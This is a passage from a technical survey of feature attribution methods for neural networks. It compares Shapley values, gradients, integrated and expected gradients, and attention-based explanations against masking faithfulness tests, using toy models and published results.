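|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C (Shapley) | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| A, C, B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The Shapley ranking has the best comprehensiveness in f and the best sufficiency in g, but not the best sufficiency in f or the best comprehensiveness in g. No method that gives f and g the same attribution scores could have the best comprehensiveness in both.

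The axioms can force a poor ranking. Suppose ten features are copies of the same evidence, so that revealing one or more of them raises the output by 0.8, and an unrelated feature C raises it by 0.1. The output is 0.1 when everything is hidden and 1.0 for the full input. The copies must share their 0.8 equally, so each gets 0.08 and C ranks first with 0.1. Keeping only C gives an output of 0.2, a sufficiency of 0.8, while keeping only one copy gives 0.9, a sufficiency of 0.1. The Shapley values correctly describe the average effects, but someone who used them to pick the single most useful feature to keep would pick the wrong one.

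Shapley rankings can still do well, as they did in Blücher and colleagues' tests on images. Covert and colleagues report the best overall results for a network trained to predict Shapley values. Such results depend on the model, the replacement function and the accuracy of the estimates, and the rankings need to be tested even though Shapley values satisfy the axioms.

### What a Shapley value says about small changes

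People also use SHAP to predict what would happen if a feature's value changed, for example whether a higher credit score would help a loan applicant. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP cannot reliably answer such questions. The theorem covers every method that satisfies efficiency (which the paper calls completeness) and a form of linearity.

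The reason is easiest to see in a model with one feature, where efficiency requires the feature's score to equal the output on the input minus the average output on the baseline data. This difference does not determine the slope at the input. Two models get the same score if they have the same output on the input and the same average output on the baseline data, even if one rises with the feature and the other falls. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores because they differ far away from it.

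Bilodeau and colleagues extend this argument to many features. They consider a user who tries to tell any two kinds of model behavior near an input apart, such as rising and falling, from the feature's score. Sensitivity is the share of cases of one kind that the user identifies correctly, and specificity is the share for the other kind. In the worst case over possible models, the two cannot sum to more than 1, which is what random guessing achieves. The proof requires continuous features, baseline data that extend beyond the area near the input, and a class of models flexible enough to behave differently outside that area. Neural networks generally meet the last condition.

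A worst case could be rare in practice, so they also considered averages. For one-feature models of the form axⁿ − x with a random coefficient a, and under a mild condition on the baseline data, the SHAP score and the slope at x = 1 disagreed in sign between 25 and 50 percent of the time. They then trained neural networks on eight datasets and varied single features by up to 10 percent of their range. SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to the feature. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method they tested was close to guessing.

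The theorem does not directly cover masking, where a feature is either kept or hidden. But f and g show a similar limit. A's Shapley value is 0.3 in both, yet hiding A leaves f's output unchanged and lowers g's by 0.6. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which change matters and then running the model on inputs with that change.

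## Gradient saliency and expected gradients

Gradient saliency scores features by the slope of the model's output. Let F(x) be the output for the class being explained, where the input x consists of the numbers x₁, x₂, and so on. The slope with respect to xᵢ is ∂F/∂xᵢ, so adding a small δ to xᵢ changes the output by about δ · ∂F/∂xᵢ. This estimate becomes more accurate as δ gets smaller. One forward and one backward pass compute all the slopes.

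### Turning many slopes into one score

A feature usually consists of many numbers. A language model represents each token with a vector of hundreds or thousands of them, and a color pixel has three. Each number has its own slope, so a researcher has to combine the slopes into one score per feature. Three common ways are to add them up, to take the length (norm) of the vector they form, or to multiply each slope by its input number and add up the products. In this example, each feature has two numbers:

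| Feature | Input numbers | Slopes | Sum | Norm | Product with input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1, 1 | 3, −3 | 0 | 4.2 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5, 0.5 | 2, 1 | 3 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| R | 4, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The sum ranks Q first, the norm ranks P first, and the product ranks R first. The sum is the response to raising all of a feature's numbers by the same tiny amount, a change with no obvious meaning for a word vector. The norm is the steepest response to a tiny change in any direction. It is never negative, so it can't distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

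Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, call the product of gradient and input a reasonable starting point, because people already inspect linear models by multiplying coefficients by feature values. The product estimates how much the output would fall if all the feature's numbers went to zero, assuming the slopes stay the same. It is therefore a linear estimate of leave-one-out with a zero vector as the replacement. Two studies of "the gradient" may test different feature rankings if they combine the slopes differently.

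### Saturation

The formulas for the three-feature models also give outputs when a, b and c are between 0 and 1, where a value between the two means the feature is partly hidden. For a token, a value of one half could mean a vector halfway between the token's own vector and its replacement.

In f = 0.1 + 0.6·min(1, a + b) + 0.2·c, the sum a + b is 2 on the full input, and min(1, a + b) stays at 1 until that sum falls below 1. A tiny change in a or b therefore doesn't change f, and the slopes for A, B and C are 0, 0 and 0.2. This is called saturation, where the output has leveled off and the gradient is zero for features that matter. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-input example 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2 but has a slope of zero at 2.

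A classifier's confidence also levels off as it approaches 1. With two classes, this shrinks all the slopes by the same factor, which doesn't change their ranking. Saturation distorts the ranking when it affects only some features, as in f. Noise can also easily outweigh very small slopes. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the gradient of the loss is close to zero for highly confident predictions, so random effects of training can dominate it.

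The slopes in f equal the leave-one-out scores. Hiding A moves a from 1 to 0 while b stays at 1, and the output is flat all the way, so the slope at the start correctly predicts the whole change. In g = 0.1 + 0.6·a·b + 0.2·c, the slope also stays constant as a single feature disappears, and the two methods agree again. They can disagree when the slope changes along the way, as it does in a third model:

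h = 0.1 + 0.6·a·b⁵ + 0.2·c

When b is 0 or 1, b⁵ equals b, so g and h have the same output on all eight masked inputs. Hiding B lowers the output by 0.6 in both, but the slope for B on the full input is 0.6 in g and 3 in h.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues deal with saturation by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x, x′) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫ ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′) dα, with α from 0 to 1

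Here α is the share of the way from the baseline to the input. In practice, people approximate the integral with an average over evenly spaced values of α. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations were usually enough to come within 5 percent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model. If a feature is a vector, its score is the sum of the scores of the vector's entries.

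For f with a baseline of zero, a, b and c all equal α along the line. The slopes for A and B are each 0.6 in the first half, where a + b is below 1, and zero in the second half. The average slopes are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C.

These scores sum to 0.8, the difference between the outputs on the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it is the same as efficiency for Shapley values. It follows from the chain rule. As α grows, the output changes at the rate

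dF/dα = Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′), and integrating the right side gives the sum of the scores. Completeness can also be used to check the computation. If the scores do not add up to F(x) − F(x′), the average needs more steps.

The table compares four methods on the three models, listing the scores in the order A, B, C:

| Model | Gradient | Leave-one-out | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
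|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| g | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |
| h | 0.6, 3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 |

Integrated gradients match the Shapley values in f and g because C has its own separate term, worth 0.2, and A and B are interchangeable. Both methods give interchangeable features equal scores, so A and B split the remaining 0.6 evenly. In h, A and B are interchangeable on masked inputs but not at the points between them, and integrated gradients rank C above A. Sundararajan and colleagues give another example, a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients assign the whole output to x₁, while Shapley values assign half to each input. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these answers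 somewhat subjective.

Shapley values also follow paths from the baseline to the input, but each path adds one feature at a time, and the method averages over all orders. If the eight masked inputs are the corners of a cube, Shapley values follow its edges, while integrated gradients follow the diagonal through the middle and touch only two corners. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the straight line is the only single path that always gives interchangeable features the same score.

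Paths other than a straight line may have practical advantages. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) adapts the path to the model so that the least important pixels change first. In its example of a photographed flower pot, the adapted path produced less noise outside the pot than the straight line did.

### Choosing a baseline

Because of the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, a feature equal to its baseline value always scores zero. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes a hypothetical medical model and a patient whose blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal. With a baseline of all zeros, blood sugar would get no credit for the model's prediction that the patient is in danger. Similarly, the black parts of a killer whale score zero when the baseline is a black image.

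Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has an output near zero and contains no signal of its own. The second condition matters because someone could alter a picture of a microscope so that its score for "elephant" is zero, and attributions that used it as a baseline would partly describe the altered picture. They use a black image for vision and zero vectors for text. A zero vector corresponds to no real word, but they argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors. Hase and colleagues later found that zero vectors were a poor way to hide words from BERT. The advice about outputs near zero fits a classifier with 1,000 classes better than one with two. If a sentiment model gives a baseline almost no probability of being positive, it is confidently labeling that baseline negative, so 0.5 seems a more neutral target.

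Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several alternatives for images, each with its own drawback:

- **The most different image possible.** No pixel matches the baseline, but this baseline still contains a lot of information about the original.
- **A blurred copy.** It removes detail in a natural way, but favors pixels that differ from their neighbors.
- **Random noise.** Some noise pixels will happen to match the input, and those pixels will score close to zero.

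Averaging the scores over many random baselines removes most of these accidental zeros.

### Expected gradients

Expected gradients use real data as the baselines. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, start from the average of integrated gradients over baselines x′ drawn from a dataset D:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ from D of IGᵢ(x, x′)

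Integrated gradients already contain an average, over values of α spread evenly between 0 and 1. The two averages can be combined into one:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)

We can estimate this by drawing a baseline and a value of α, computing one gradient, multiplying it by the input's difference from the baseline, and averaging over many draws. This avoids computing the full integral for every baseline, though the estimate needs more gradients to converge than integrated gradients does. Erion and colleagues wanted a method that needed little compute because they computed attributions during training, to penalize models for relying on features in undesirable ways. If every draw uses the same baseline, the method becomes integrated gradients with random steps instead of evenly spaced ones.

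Completeness still holds, but the scores now sum to the output on the input minus the average output on the baselines. Suppose half of the baselines for f contain none of the three features, and the other half contain only A. The empty baselines give A, B and C scores of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The baselines containing A give 0, 0 and 0.2, because A is already present and B adds nothing to it. The averages are 0.15, 0.15 and 0.2, which sum to 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. C now ranks first, although the model and the input are the same.

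Erion and colleagues compared the method with others in 18 masking tests on synthetic data with 60 features, in which some groups of three features were almost perfectly correlated. The tests kept or removed the top features, ranked by positive, negative or absolute scores, and replaced the masked features with averages, resampled values or imputed values. The table shows four of the tests that used averages. Higher is better in all of them.

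| Method | Keep positive | Remove positive | Keep absolute | Remove absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 3.731 | 3.612 | 0.906 | 0.897 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.667 | 3.539 | 0.905 | 0.872 |
| Gradients | 0.096 | 0.035 | 0.838 | 0.729 |
| Random scores | 0.033 | −0.053 | 0.593 | 0.400 |

Expected gradients beat integrated gradients on 17 of the 18 tests, but never by more than about 7 percent. Erion and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00007, but they calculated it as if the 18 results were independent, when all of them use the same dataset. On a second dataset, with independent features, expected gradients came first or tied for first on every test. All the replacement values came from the data, which may favor a method whose baselines also come from the data.

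Plain gradients were close to random on the signed tests but much better on the absolute ones, probably because the features average zero, so about half their values are negative. A feature with a slope of 2 and a value of −1 lowers the output, although its slope is positive. In a linear model, expected gradients equal the slope times the feature's difference from its average, which has the right sign. Much of their advantage over plain gradients on these tests probably comes from this multiplication rather than from averaging over a path.

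Sturmfels and colleagues tested expected gradients on images of handwritten digits in which the brightness of the top-left corner revealed the digit, so they knew the network's main evidence. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, and removing it confirmed that the network relied on it heavily. An edge detector, which ignores the network, produced a more plausible picture by highlighting the digits. However, *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that expected gradients often exaggerate the importance of irrelevant background in natural photographs.

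### Why gradient methods can fail a masking test

A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to the input, but a masking test replaces whole features. If the output levels off or bends between the original and masked inputs, a correct gradient can still rank features poorly for the test. For f, the gradient ranks C first and misses the joint effect of A and B, as leave-one-out does.

Integrated and expected gradients use gradients along the whole path from the baseline to the input, but the test never uses most of the inputs on that path. The model h has the same masked outputs as g, so any given ranking gets the same sufficiency and comprehensiveness in both. But integrated gradients rank the features differently in the two models, because their outputs differ on partly hidden inputs. Ordinary training doesn't determine how a model should respond to a partly hidden word. Sturmfels and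 colleagues note that blends of a baseline and a photograph also lie outside the training data. Counterfactual training probably won't solve this problem, because it teaches the model to handle missing tokens, not blends of two vectors.

The blends can also strongly influence the scores. When Sturmfels and colleagues moved gradually from a baseline to a photograph, the network's output for the correct class rose early and then leveled off. Most of the large gradients therefore came from blends close to the baseline.

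Completeness constrains only the sum of all the scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues, 2017) generalizes it to sets of n features and calls this property sensitivity-n. For f, no scores can satisfy sensitivity-n for both n = 1 and n = 2. Hiding A or B alone has no effect, so each would need a score of zero. But hiding both lowers the output by 0.6, so their scores would also need to sum to 0.6.

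A different baseline can make the mismatch worse. The expected gradients computed above for f rank the features C, A, B, while integrated gradients with a baseline of zero rank them A, B, C. If the test hides features by setting them to zero, the ranking from expected gradients does worse on both comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing the top-ranked pixels with either an average value or a blurred version. Baselines made of training images or uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also used blurring. The researchers suggest that noise and training images might likewise do better in tests that use them as replacements, but did not test this.

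### Changing the gradient without changing the prediction

Srinivas and Fleuret describe a more basic problem with gradients of logits, the raw class scores that softmax converts into probabilities. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If a two-class model has logits of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88. Adding 5·c to both logits, where c is the value of some feature, leaves this and every other prediction unchanged, but raises the slope of each logit with respect to c by 5. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can make the gradients look like almost anything.

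Integrated gradients of a logit have the same weakness, since the added term contributes 5 times the feature's difference from its baseline. Leave-one-out also has it when v(S) is a logit. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy in masking tests instead of logits. Sturmfels and colleagues measured logits in their comparison of baselines, so this objection applies to it.

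This trick doesn't work on probabilities or the loss, but a weaker one does. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, rapid ripple, ε·sin(m·x), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while its slope can change by as much as 10. The ripple affects integrated gradients much less. If it depends on a single feature, that feature's score changes by at most 0.002, because the ups and downs along the path cancel.

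These arguments show that two models can make the same or nearly the same predictions and have very different gradients, but not that ordinary training produces such models. Srinivas and Fleuret wanted to understand why the gradients of trained networks often look sensible. They suggest that a class's logit also works as a rough model of what images of that class look like, so the gradient might reflect this model rather than how the network tells classes apart.

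To test the idea, they trained an image classifier to make its hidden model more accurate, which lowered its classification accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 percent. They then replaced the pixels with the lowest gradient scores, which should matter least. The new network's gradients identified unimportant pixels better than the standard network's did. Surprisingly, this was true even when the standard network did the classifying, which suggests that ordinary gradients are a noisy guide to what a model depends on.

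### Adding curvature and attention

Two methods from 2026 combine gradients with other information to explain language models that generate text one token at a time. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, score each input token i by its effect on a chosen output token:

score of i = Mᵢ · (β·Sᵢ + γ·Iᵢ)

Mᵢ measures how much information can flow from token i to the output position, based on attention weights and the size of the vectors that attention passes on. Sᵢ measures curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the token's vector changes. Iᵢ measures how much the model's distribution over possible output tokens changes when token i is masked, which makes it a form of leave-one-out. The weights β and γ set the balance between Sᵢ and Iᵢ.

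Pramanik and colleagues include curvature because the gradient can be zero even when a larger change would affect the output. But curvature at the input can also be zero in that case. Near the full input, f is constant in a and b, so their gradients and curvature are all zero. Masking either one alone also leaves f unchanged, so A and B would score zero whatever the weights. Sᵢ also uses only the curvature within a single token's vector, so it leaves out interactions between tokens, such as the product a·b in g.

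Huang and Chan propose Grad-ELLM, which needs no masked inputs. At each layer, it takes the gradient of the next token's logit with respect to the attention output. It multiplies this gradient entry by entry with the vector that each input token contributes, sums the products, and weights the total by how closely the token's key matches the current position's query. It then sets negative totals to zero and combines the layers. A token that lowers the logit at some layer therefore gets the same score there as an irrelevant one. The method also uses the gradient of a single logit, so adding the same function to every logit could change its scores without changing the text that the model generates.

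## Attention weights as attributions

Gradients need an extra backward pass through the model. Attention weights need no extra pass, because models with an attention mechanism already compute them for every prediction. An attention mechanism combines the vectors of several features into one, and the weights set each feature's share:

1. Compare each feature's vector with a query vector, which might represent a question about a picture. This gives the feature a score sᵢ.
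2. Turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, using the softmax function: αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ).
3. Multiply each feature's value vector vᵢ, which carries its information, by its weight and add up the results: Σ αᵢvᵢ.

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. According to *Is Attention Interpretable?* (Serrano and Smith, 2019), people who read such weights as an explanation assume that an item with a higher weight than another was more important to the model's output.

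### What the weights leave out

Suppose a model computes the logit z of a class from the weighted sum, so that z = Σ αᵢcᵢ, where cᵢ measures how strongly feature i's value vector supports the class. The table shows three features, with z = 0.8. The last column gives the drop in z when an attention mask hides the feature and rescales the other weights.

| Feature | Weight αᵢ | cᵢ | αᵢcᵢ | Drop in z when hidden |
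|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.45 |
| Q | 0.3 | 3 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| R | 0.1 | −4 | −0.4 | −0.53 |

P has the highest weight, but hiding it raises the logit because its cᵢ is below the weighted average z. Hiding input i lowers the logit by αᵢ(cᵢ − z)/(1 − αᵢ), so the weight affects the size of the change, but the sign of the change depends on the value vector.

The weights are also the same whichever class we want to explain, although each class has its own values of cᵢ. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives the example of a language model that assigns almost equal probabilities to "cat" and "dog" as the next word. The model would probably give high weights to tokens relevant to either word, although it outputs only one.

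In transformers, information can also bypass the weighted sum through residual connections, which add each token's existing vector to the attention layer's output. A token's information can therefore be kept even if its attention weight is zero. If earlier layers have mixed the tokens, the vector at one word's position may also contain mostly information about other words.

### One set of weights or many layers

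These omissions matter less in some architectures than in others. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Attention for Image Captioning and Visual Question Answering* (2017) introduced UpDn, a model that answers questions about pictures. *A Comprehensive Survey on Visual Question Answering Datasets and Algorithms* (2024) explains that the model weights the vectors of the detected objects according to the question. The layers that choose the answer receive only the question and the weighted sum of these vectors.

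This gives raw attention a good chance of passing a masking test. Suppose the top-ranked objects have a combined weight of m. Let k be the weighted average of their vectors and r the weighted average of the rest. The full sum is m·k + (1 − m)·r. If an attention mask keeps only the top-ranked objects, the sum becomes k, a change of (1 − m)(k − r). If it hides them, the sum becomes r, a change of m(r − k). When the top-ranked objects have 90 percent of the weight, hiding them moves the vector nine times as far as keeping only them.

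A large move doesn't have to lower the model's confidence, as with feature P. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* that raw attention did well on sufficiency for UpDn, although hiding the region with the highest weight raised confidence in about 40 percent of cases. The argument also depends on the test using an attention mask. If the test replaces an object's vector instead, the model computes new weights and may give the replacement a large one.

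A transformer repeats the process in many layers, each with several attention heads, which are separate attention mechanisms with their own weights. Suppose a two-layer transformer classifies the phrase "not good" from the final vector of a summary token. In the first layer, the position of "good" has an attention weight of 1 on "not". In the second, the summary token has a weight of 0.9 on the position of "good" and 0.1 on that of "not". The last-layer weights rank "good" far above "not", but the vector at the position of "good" also contains information about "not".

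Hiding a word can have a large effect even if its last-layer weight is small, because its information may already have moved to other tokens. Hiding it also changes the other tokens' vectors, which changes the attention weights in later layers. Raw attention can therefore fail a masking test on a transformer even if it would pass on UpDn.

### The dispute over attention

The main dispute began with recurrent networks, which also mix tokens before the attention layer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested an LSTM that read each text in both directions, so every word could influence the vector at every position. They compared it with networks trained to process each word separately before the attention layer.

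They used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the ranking of words by attention matched the rankings by gradients and by leave-one-out. τ is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones. For the first three datasets in the table, the figures cover one of the two classes, and the other class gave similar results.

| Dataset | Gradients, LSTM | Gradients, words processed separately | Leave-one-out, LSTM |
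|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.77 | 0.35 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| CNN question answering | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Attention agreed much better with gradients when the network encoded each word separately than when an LSTM mixed information across words. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that many irrelevant words could add noise and lower the correlations. But noise alone would not explain why gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed with each other better than either did with the LSTM's attention.

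Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained networks while keeping the word vectors fixed. In one negative film review, the highest weight was on "waste". They found a very different set of weights that emphasized "was" and gave the same prediction, and randomly shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For other texts, they often found weights that differed from the originals almost as much as possible but changed the output by at most 0.01. Positive predictions on a diabetes dataset were an exception, probably because a few words in the medical records strongly indicate the disease. Jain and Wallace argue that if two sets of weights suggest different reasons for the same prediction, neither can be trusted as its explanation.

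Shuffling the weights may sometimes have so little effect because the cᵢ in z = Σ αᵢcᵢ are similar. If every cᵢ equals 2, for example, then z is 2 whatever the weights are. Liu and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Mohankumar and colleagues concluded that attention fails to explain LSTMs because the vectors at different positions are similar.

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention identifies the most important vectors entering the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest, and recorded when the predicted class changed. Removing the vector with the highest weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. But in 84 to 90 percent of cases in networks that weighted whole sentences, neither removal changed the predicted class.

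They then removed vectors one at a time until the predicted class changed, ordering them either by attention weight or by the gradient of the output with respect to that weight. In each of the 16 networks that mixed information between words before the final attention layer, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In networks without such mixing, attention did about as well as gradients or better. These results fit Jain and Wallace's correlations, although the two studies used different tests.

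Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the altered weights. A trained network computes its weights with parameters learned together with its other layers, but Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for every text, so no single network had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also question some of the datasets. Attention was hardly needed on AG News, where giving all words equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification quality, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

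They therefore trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention weights. The networks did so, though their weights differed less from the originals than those chosen separately for each text. On IMDb, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original. Its output differed from the original's by 0.014 on average, while its attention weights differed by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69.

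One experiment tested whether the original attention weights contained useful information by giving them to a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table shows this network's F1 scores with weights from different sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Short film reviews (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
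| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| LSTM trained to have different weights | 0.503 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were the most useful on all three datasets. On a fourth, about types of anemia, the alternative weights did equally well. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention learns something meaningful about the relationship between words and labels. But a word can be useful to another network even if the original one barely depends on it, so this is weak evidence of faithfulness. The existence of alternative weights is not decisive either, since it doesn't show what happens when a highly weighted word is removed. The comparison with leave-one-out addresses that question more directly, and attention in recurrent networks did poorly on it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that anyone who wants faithful importance scores for input tokens should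 use methods designed to produce them.

Liu and colleagues added a test of whether an attribution gets the direction of an effect right. The test hides the feature with the largest absolute score and checks whether confidence moves in the direction that the score's sign implies. Raw attention is never negative, so any rise in confidence is a violation. The test is still relevant to attention, which is not meant to distinguish support from opposition, because people who highlight the top-ranked words usually present them as reasons for the prediction. The test counts a tiny change in the wrong direction as a full violation and examines only one feature, so it complements the usual faithfulness scores rather than replacing them.

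Liu and colleagues averaged the results over several datasets and three replacement functions. For recurrent, convolutional and other relatively simple attention models, raw attention had a violation rate of 30.9 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for random scores. For transformers, the rates were 45.4 and 46.8 percent, so choosing the feature with the highest weight was hardly better than choosing one at random. In a separate experiment on simpler models, violations became more common for almost all attribution methods as the researchers added layers.

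### Following attention through the layers

Attention rollout, introduced in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to account for mixing and residual connections. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives the usual procedure:

1. In each layer, average the weights of all heads. The result is a matrix A, with one row for each position that receives information.
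2. Compute 0.5·A + 0.5·I, where I is the identity matrix. This assumes that half of each vector comes from attention and half from the residual connection.
3. Multiply these matrices from the first layer to the last.
4. Read off the summary token's row, which contains a score for each input token.

Suppose that in the first layer of the "not good" example, "not" attends only to itself and the summary token attends equally to both words. Rollout then gives "not" 0.40, "good" 0.35 and the summary token 0.25, which reverses the order of the two words in the last-layer weights. But this result depends on the assumed half-and-half split, and rollout still ignores the value vectors and the class being explained. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the model's vectors change.

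A related method, attention flow, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each input token to the output. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling a text's length multiplies the running time by 16, compared with 4 for rollout.

Rollout has not been a reliable improvement. *AtMan* (2023) adapted it to models that generate text and found that much of the attention was concentrated on the last two image patches, whatever the picture showed. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that rollout did worse than a simple average of attention weights in masking tests of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on three datasets.

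### Adding gradients and relevance

Attention times gradient multiplies each weight by the slope of the output with respect to that weight:

score of i = αᵢ · ∂z/∂αᵢ

In the model with features P, Q and R, the slope is cᵢ, so the scores are 0.3, 0.9 and −0.4. They depend on the direction of the value vectors and are specific to the class. Q now ranks first, and masking it lowers the logit. P still has a positive score although masking it raises the logit, because the slope is computed with the other weights held fixed, while an attention mask rescales them.

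Transformers need a further step to combine attention across layers. Liu and colleagues tested a method by Chefer and colleagues that combines the products of attention weights and gradients from every layer. The table shows the violation rates of several methods.

| Method | Simpler attention models (%) | Transformers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 42.5 | 46.8 |
| Raw attention | 30.9 | 45.4 |
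| Attention times length of value vector | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Rollout | n/a | 43.4 |
| Integrated gradients | 9.5 | 41.9 |
| Attention times gradient, last layer in transformers | 6.9 | 28.7 |
| Attention times gradient, all layers | n/a | 21.2 |

The gradient's sign and size both help reduce attention's violation rate. On VQA 2.0, a dataset of questions about photographs, raw attention had a violation rate of 40 percent. Multiplying attention by only the gradient's sign reduced the rate to 27 percent, and multiplying it by only the gradient's size reduced the rate to 25 percent. Multiplying it by the full gradient reduced the rate to 6 percent.

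Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides the output score among the quantities that produced it, one layer at a time. Attention complicates this because the input affects both the weights and the value vectors. AttnLRP, developed by Achtibat and colleagues in 2024, handles it as follows:

1. Start with the logit of the chosen output and work backward.
2. Where the model adds terms together, divide the relevance in proportion to their contributions.
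3. Where it multiplies a weight by a value vector, assign half of the relevance to each.
4. Pass the weights' relevance back through the softmax with a linear approximation. If weight αᵢ has relevance Rᵢ, its score sᵢ receives sᵢ · (Rᵢ − αᵢ · ΣRⱼ).
5. Continue to the input, and add up the relevance that reaches each token's vector.

The weights of P, Q and R receive half of the total relevance, split as 0.15, 0.45 and −0.2. The terms in parentheses are then −0.09, 0.33 and −0.24. These have the same signs as the effects of masking, because the softmax step reflects the fact that raising one weight lowers the others.

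Jantsch and colleagues use the same approximation in their own method. They note that it is stable but does not preserve total relevance, so the final scores need not sum to the output. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), AttnLRP scored within 0.03 of both integrated gradients and expected gradients on four grammar tasks (scores between 1.09 and 1.27). The methods there ranked attention heads and other internal components rather than input tokens, so the result is only indirect evidence about input attributions.

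### Learning which heads to use

Averaging all attention heads treats them as equally informative. Cohen-Wang and colleagues asked Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model, for the length of a football player's shortest field goal. One head in layer 19 gave high weights to the three distances mentioned in the answer, while two heads in other layers gave them to seemingly unrelated parts of the text.

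Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head from masking experiments:

score of source i = Σ θₕ · (attention from head h to source i)

The sum runs over all heads in all layers. A source can be a token, a sentence or a longer passage, and its attention is the total over its tokens, averaged over the tokens of the response. Training has four steps:

1. Take 2,000 example prompts and the model's responses to them.
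2. For each example, draw 32 random masks that hide each source with a probability of one half, and record the probability of the original response under each mask.
3. Predict the effect of each mask by adding up the scores of the sources it keeps.
4. Adjust the coefficients, which start out equal, until the predictions correlate as closely as possible with the measured probabilities on a logit scale.

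After training, AT2 needs no masked inputs to explain a new response. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared it with average attention, gradient norms and a regression on 32 to 256 masked versions of each prompt. In one test, they hid the five highest-ranked sources and measured how much less likely the response became. In the other, they checked whether summed scores predicted the effects of random masks.

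AT2 consistently beat average attention and gradients on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. It performed about as well as the regression with many masks, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. Removing less relevant passages from HotpotQA prompts improved the models' answers more when the passages were scored with AT2 than with average attention or a 32-mask regression.

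AT2 has an advantage over average attention and gradients in these tests because it is also trained on masked inputs. Its success still shows that attention weights contain enough information to predict the effects of masking.

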